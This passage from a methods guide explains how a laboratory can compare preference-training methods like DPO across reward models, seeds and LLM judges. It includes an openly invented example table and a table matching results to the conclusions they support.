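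A laboratory with less money should cut seeds and methods before reward models. Training two methods on each of four reward models with one seed takes eight runs, and scoring each run with two judges takes 16 scorings. This gives one method's lead over the other for each reward model. Training noise is already part of the spread between these four leads, so the interval for the average lead remains valid. One run per cell isn't enough to separate the interaction between method and reward model from noise. *DEPART* (2026), an analysis of multilingual benchmarks, leaves the highest-order interaction out of its model for this reason. Training both methods with two more seeds on one of the reward models adds four runs and gives a rough measure of the noise.

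With only four runs, a laboratory can fill in a two-by-two table of methods and reward models. It should then name the two reward models in its claim.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A laboratory runs the full test, comparing its new method with DPO and with a stronger rival. Reward models A, B and D were trained on human votes, and C was trained on GPT-4's verdicts. The three judges are a GPT, a Gemini and a Claude model. Each entry is the new method's lead in points, averaged over three seeds. The standard deviation across repeated runs is about 1 point.

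| Reward model | Lead over DPO: GPT judge | Lead over DPO: Gemini judge | Lead over DPO: Claude judge | Lead over the rival: Gemini judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| B | 4.2 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| C | 8.9 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| D | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| **Average** | **4.8** | **3.1** | **3.0** | **0.9** |
| 95% interval over reward models | 0.3 to 9.3 | 1.6 to 4.5 | 2.1 to 3.9 | −0.9 to 2.7 |

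Training noise alone would make the leads over DPO under any one judge vary by about 0.8 points. The leads vary by 0.9 points under the Gemini judge and 0.6 under the Claude judge, so there is no evidence under these judges that the lead depends on the reward model. Under the GPT judge they vary by 2.8 points, almost entirely because of reward model C. The GPT judge gives a lead 6 points larger than the other two judges do for C, but about 0.4 points larger for A, B and D.

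The new method probably learns C's preferences more thoroughly than DPO does, including some that C took from GPT-4 and that the GPT judge shares. But the other two judges could be missing a real improvement, so the laboratory should ask people to compare outputs from the new-method and DPO models trained with C. If it had trained only with C and scored only with GPT, it would have published a lead of 8.9 points.

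The intervals don't include noise from the prompts. Suppose a bootstrap over prompts puts this noise at 0.8 points for the Gemini judge. Adding it widens the interval for the lead over DPO to about 1.2–4.9 points, which still excludes zero. The laboratory can say that its method beats DPO by about 3 points with reward models like these, but not that it beats the rival.

### Which results support which conclusions

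The table assumes that the laboratory has matched the methods' information and tuning.

| Result | What the laboratory can conclude |
|---|---|
| The new method leads with every reward model and judge, and the interval over reward models excludes zero | The method is better with reward models of this kind, by the average lead and within its interval |
| It leads with every reward model tested, but the interval includes zero | It did better with these reward models, and others may differ |
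| The lead changes with the reward model by more than training noise explains | Method and reward model interact, so each needs its own figure |
| The order of the methods reverses between reward models, beyond the noise | Neither method is better in general, and only combinations have a ranking |
| Scores change with the reward model but hardly with the method | The gain comes from the reward model |
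| The lead is large only when the judge is related to the training reward model | Shared preferences probably inflate it, and the smaller lead under unrelated judges is the safer estimate |
| The judges disagree about the order whichever reward model supplied the training signal | The result depends on the judge until people vote |
| The judges agree with one another but people disagree with them | The method satisfies the judges better, which doesn't make it better for users |
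| The lead disappears when the models are equally far from the reference model | The new method trained harder, and the old one might catch up with more training |
| The interval over prompts excludes zero, but each method had one training run | One trained model is better than the other, and the methods remain unranked unless the lead is far larger than training noise |
| One method does as well on average but sometimes collapses | The method is less reliable, and the report should say how many runs failed |
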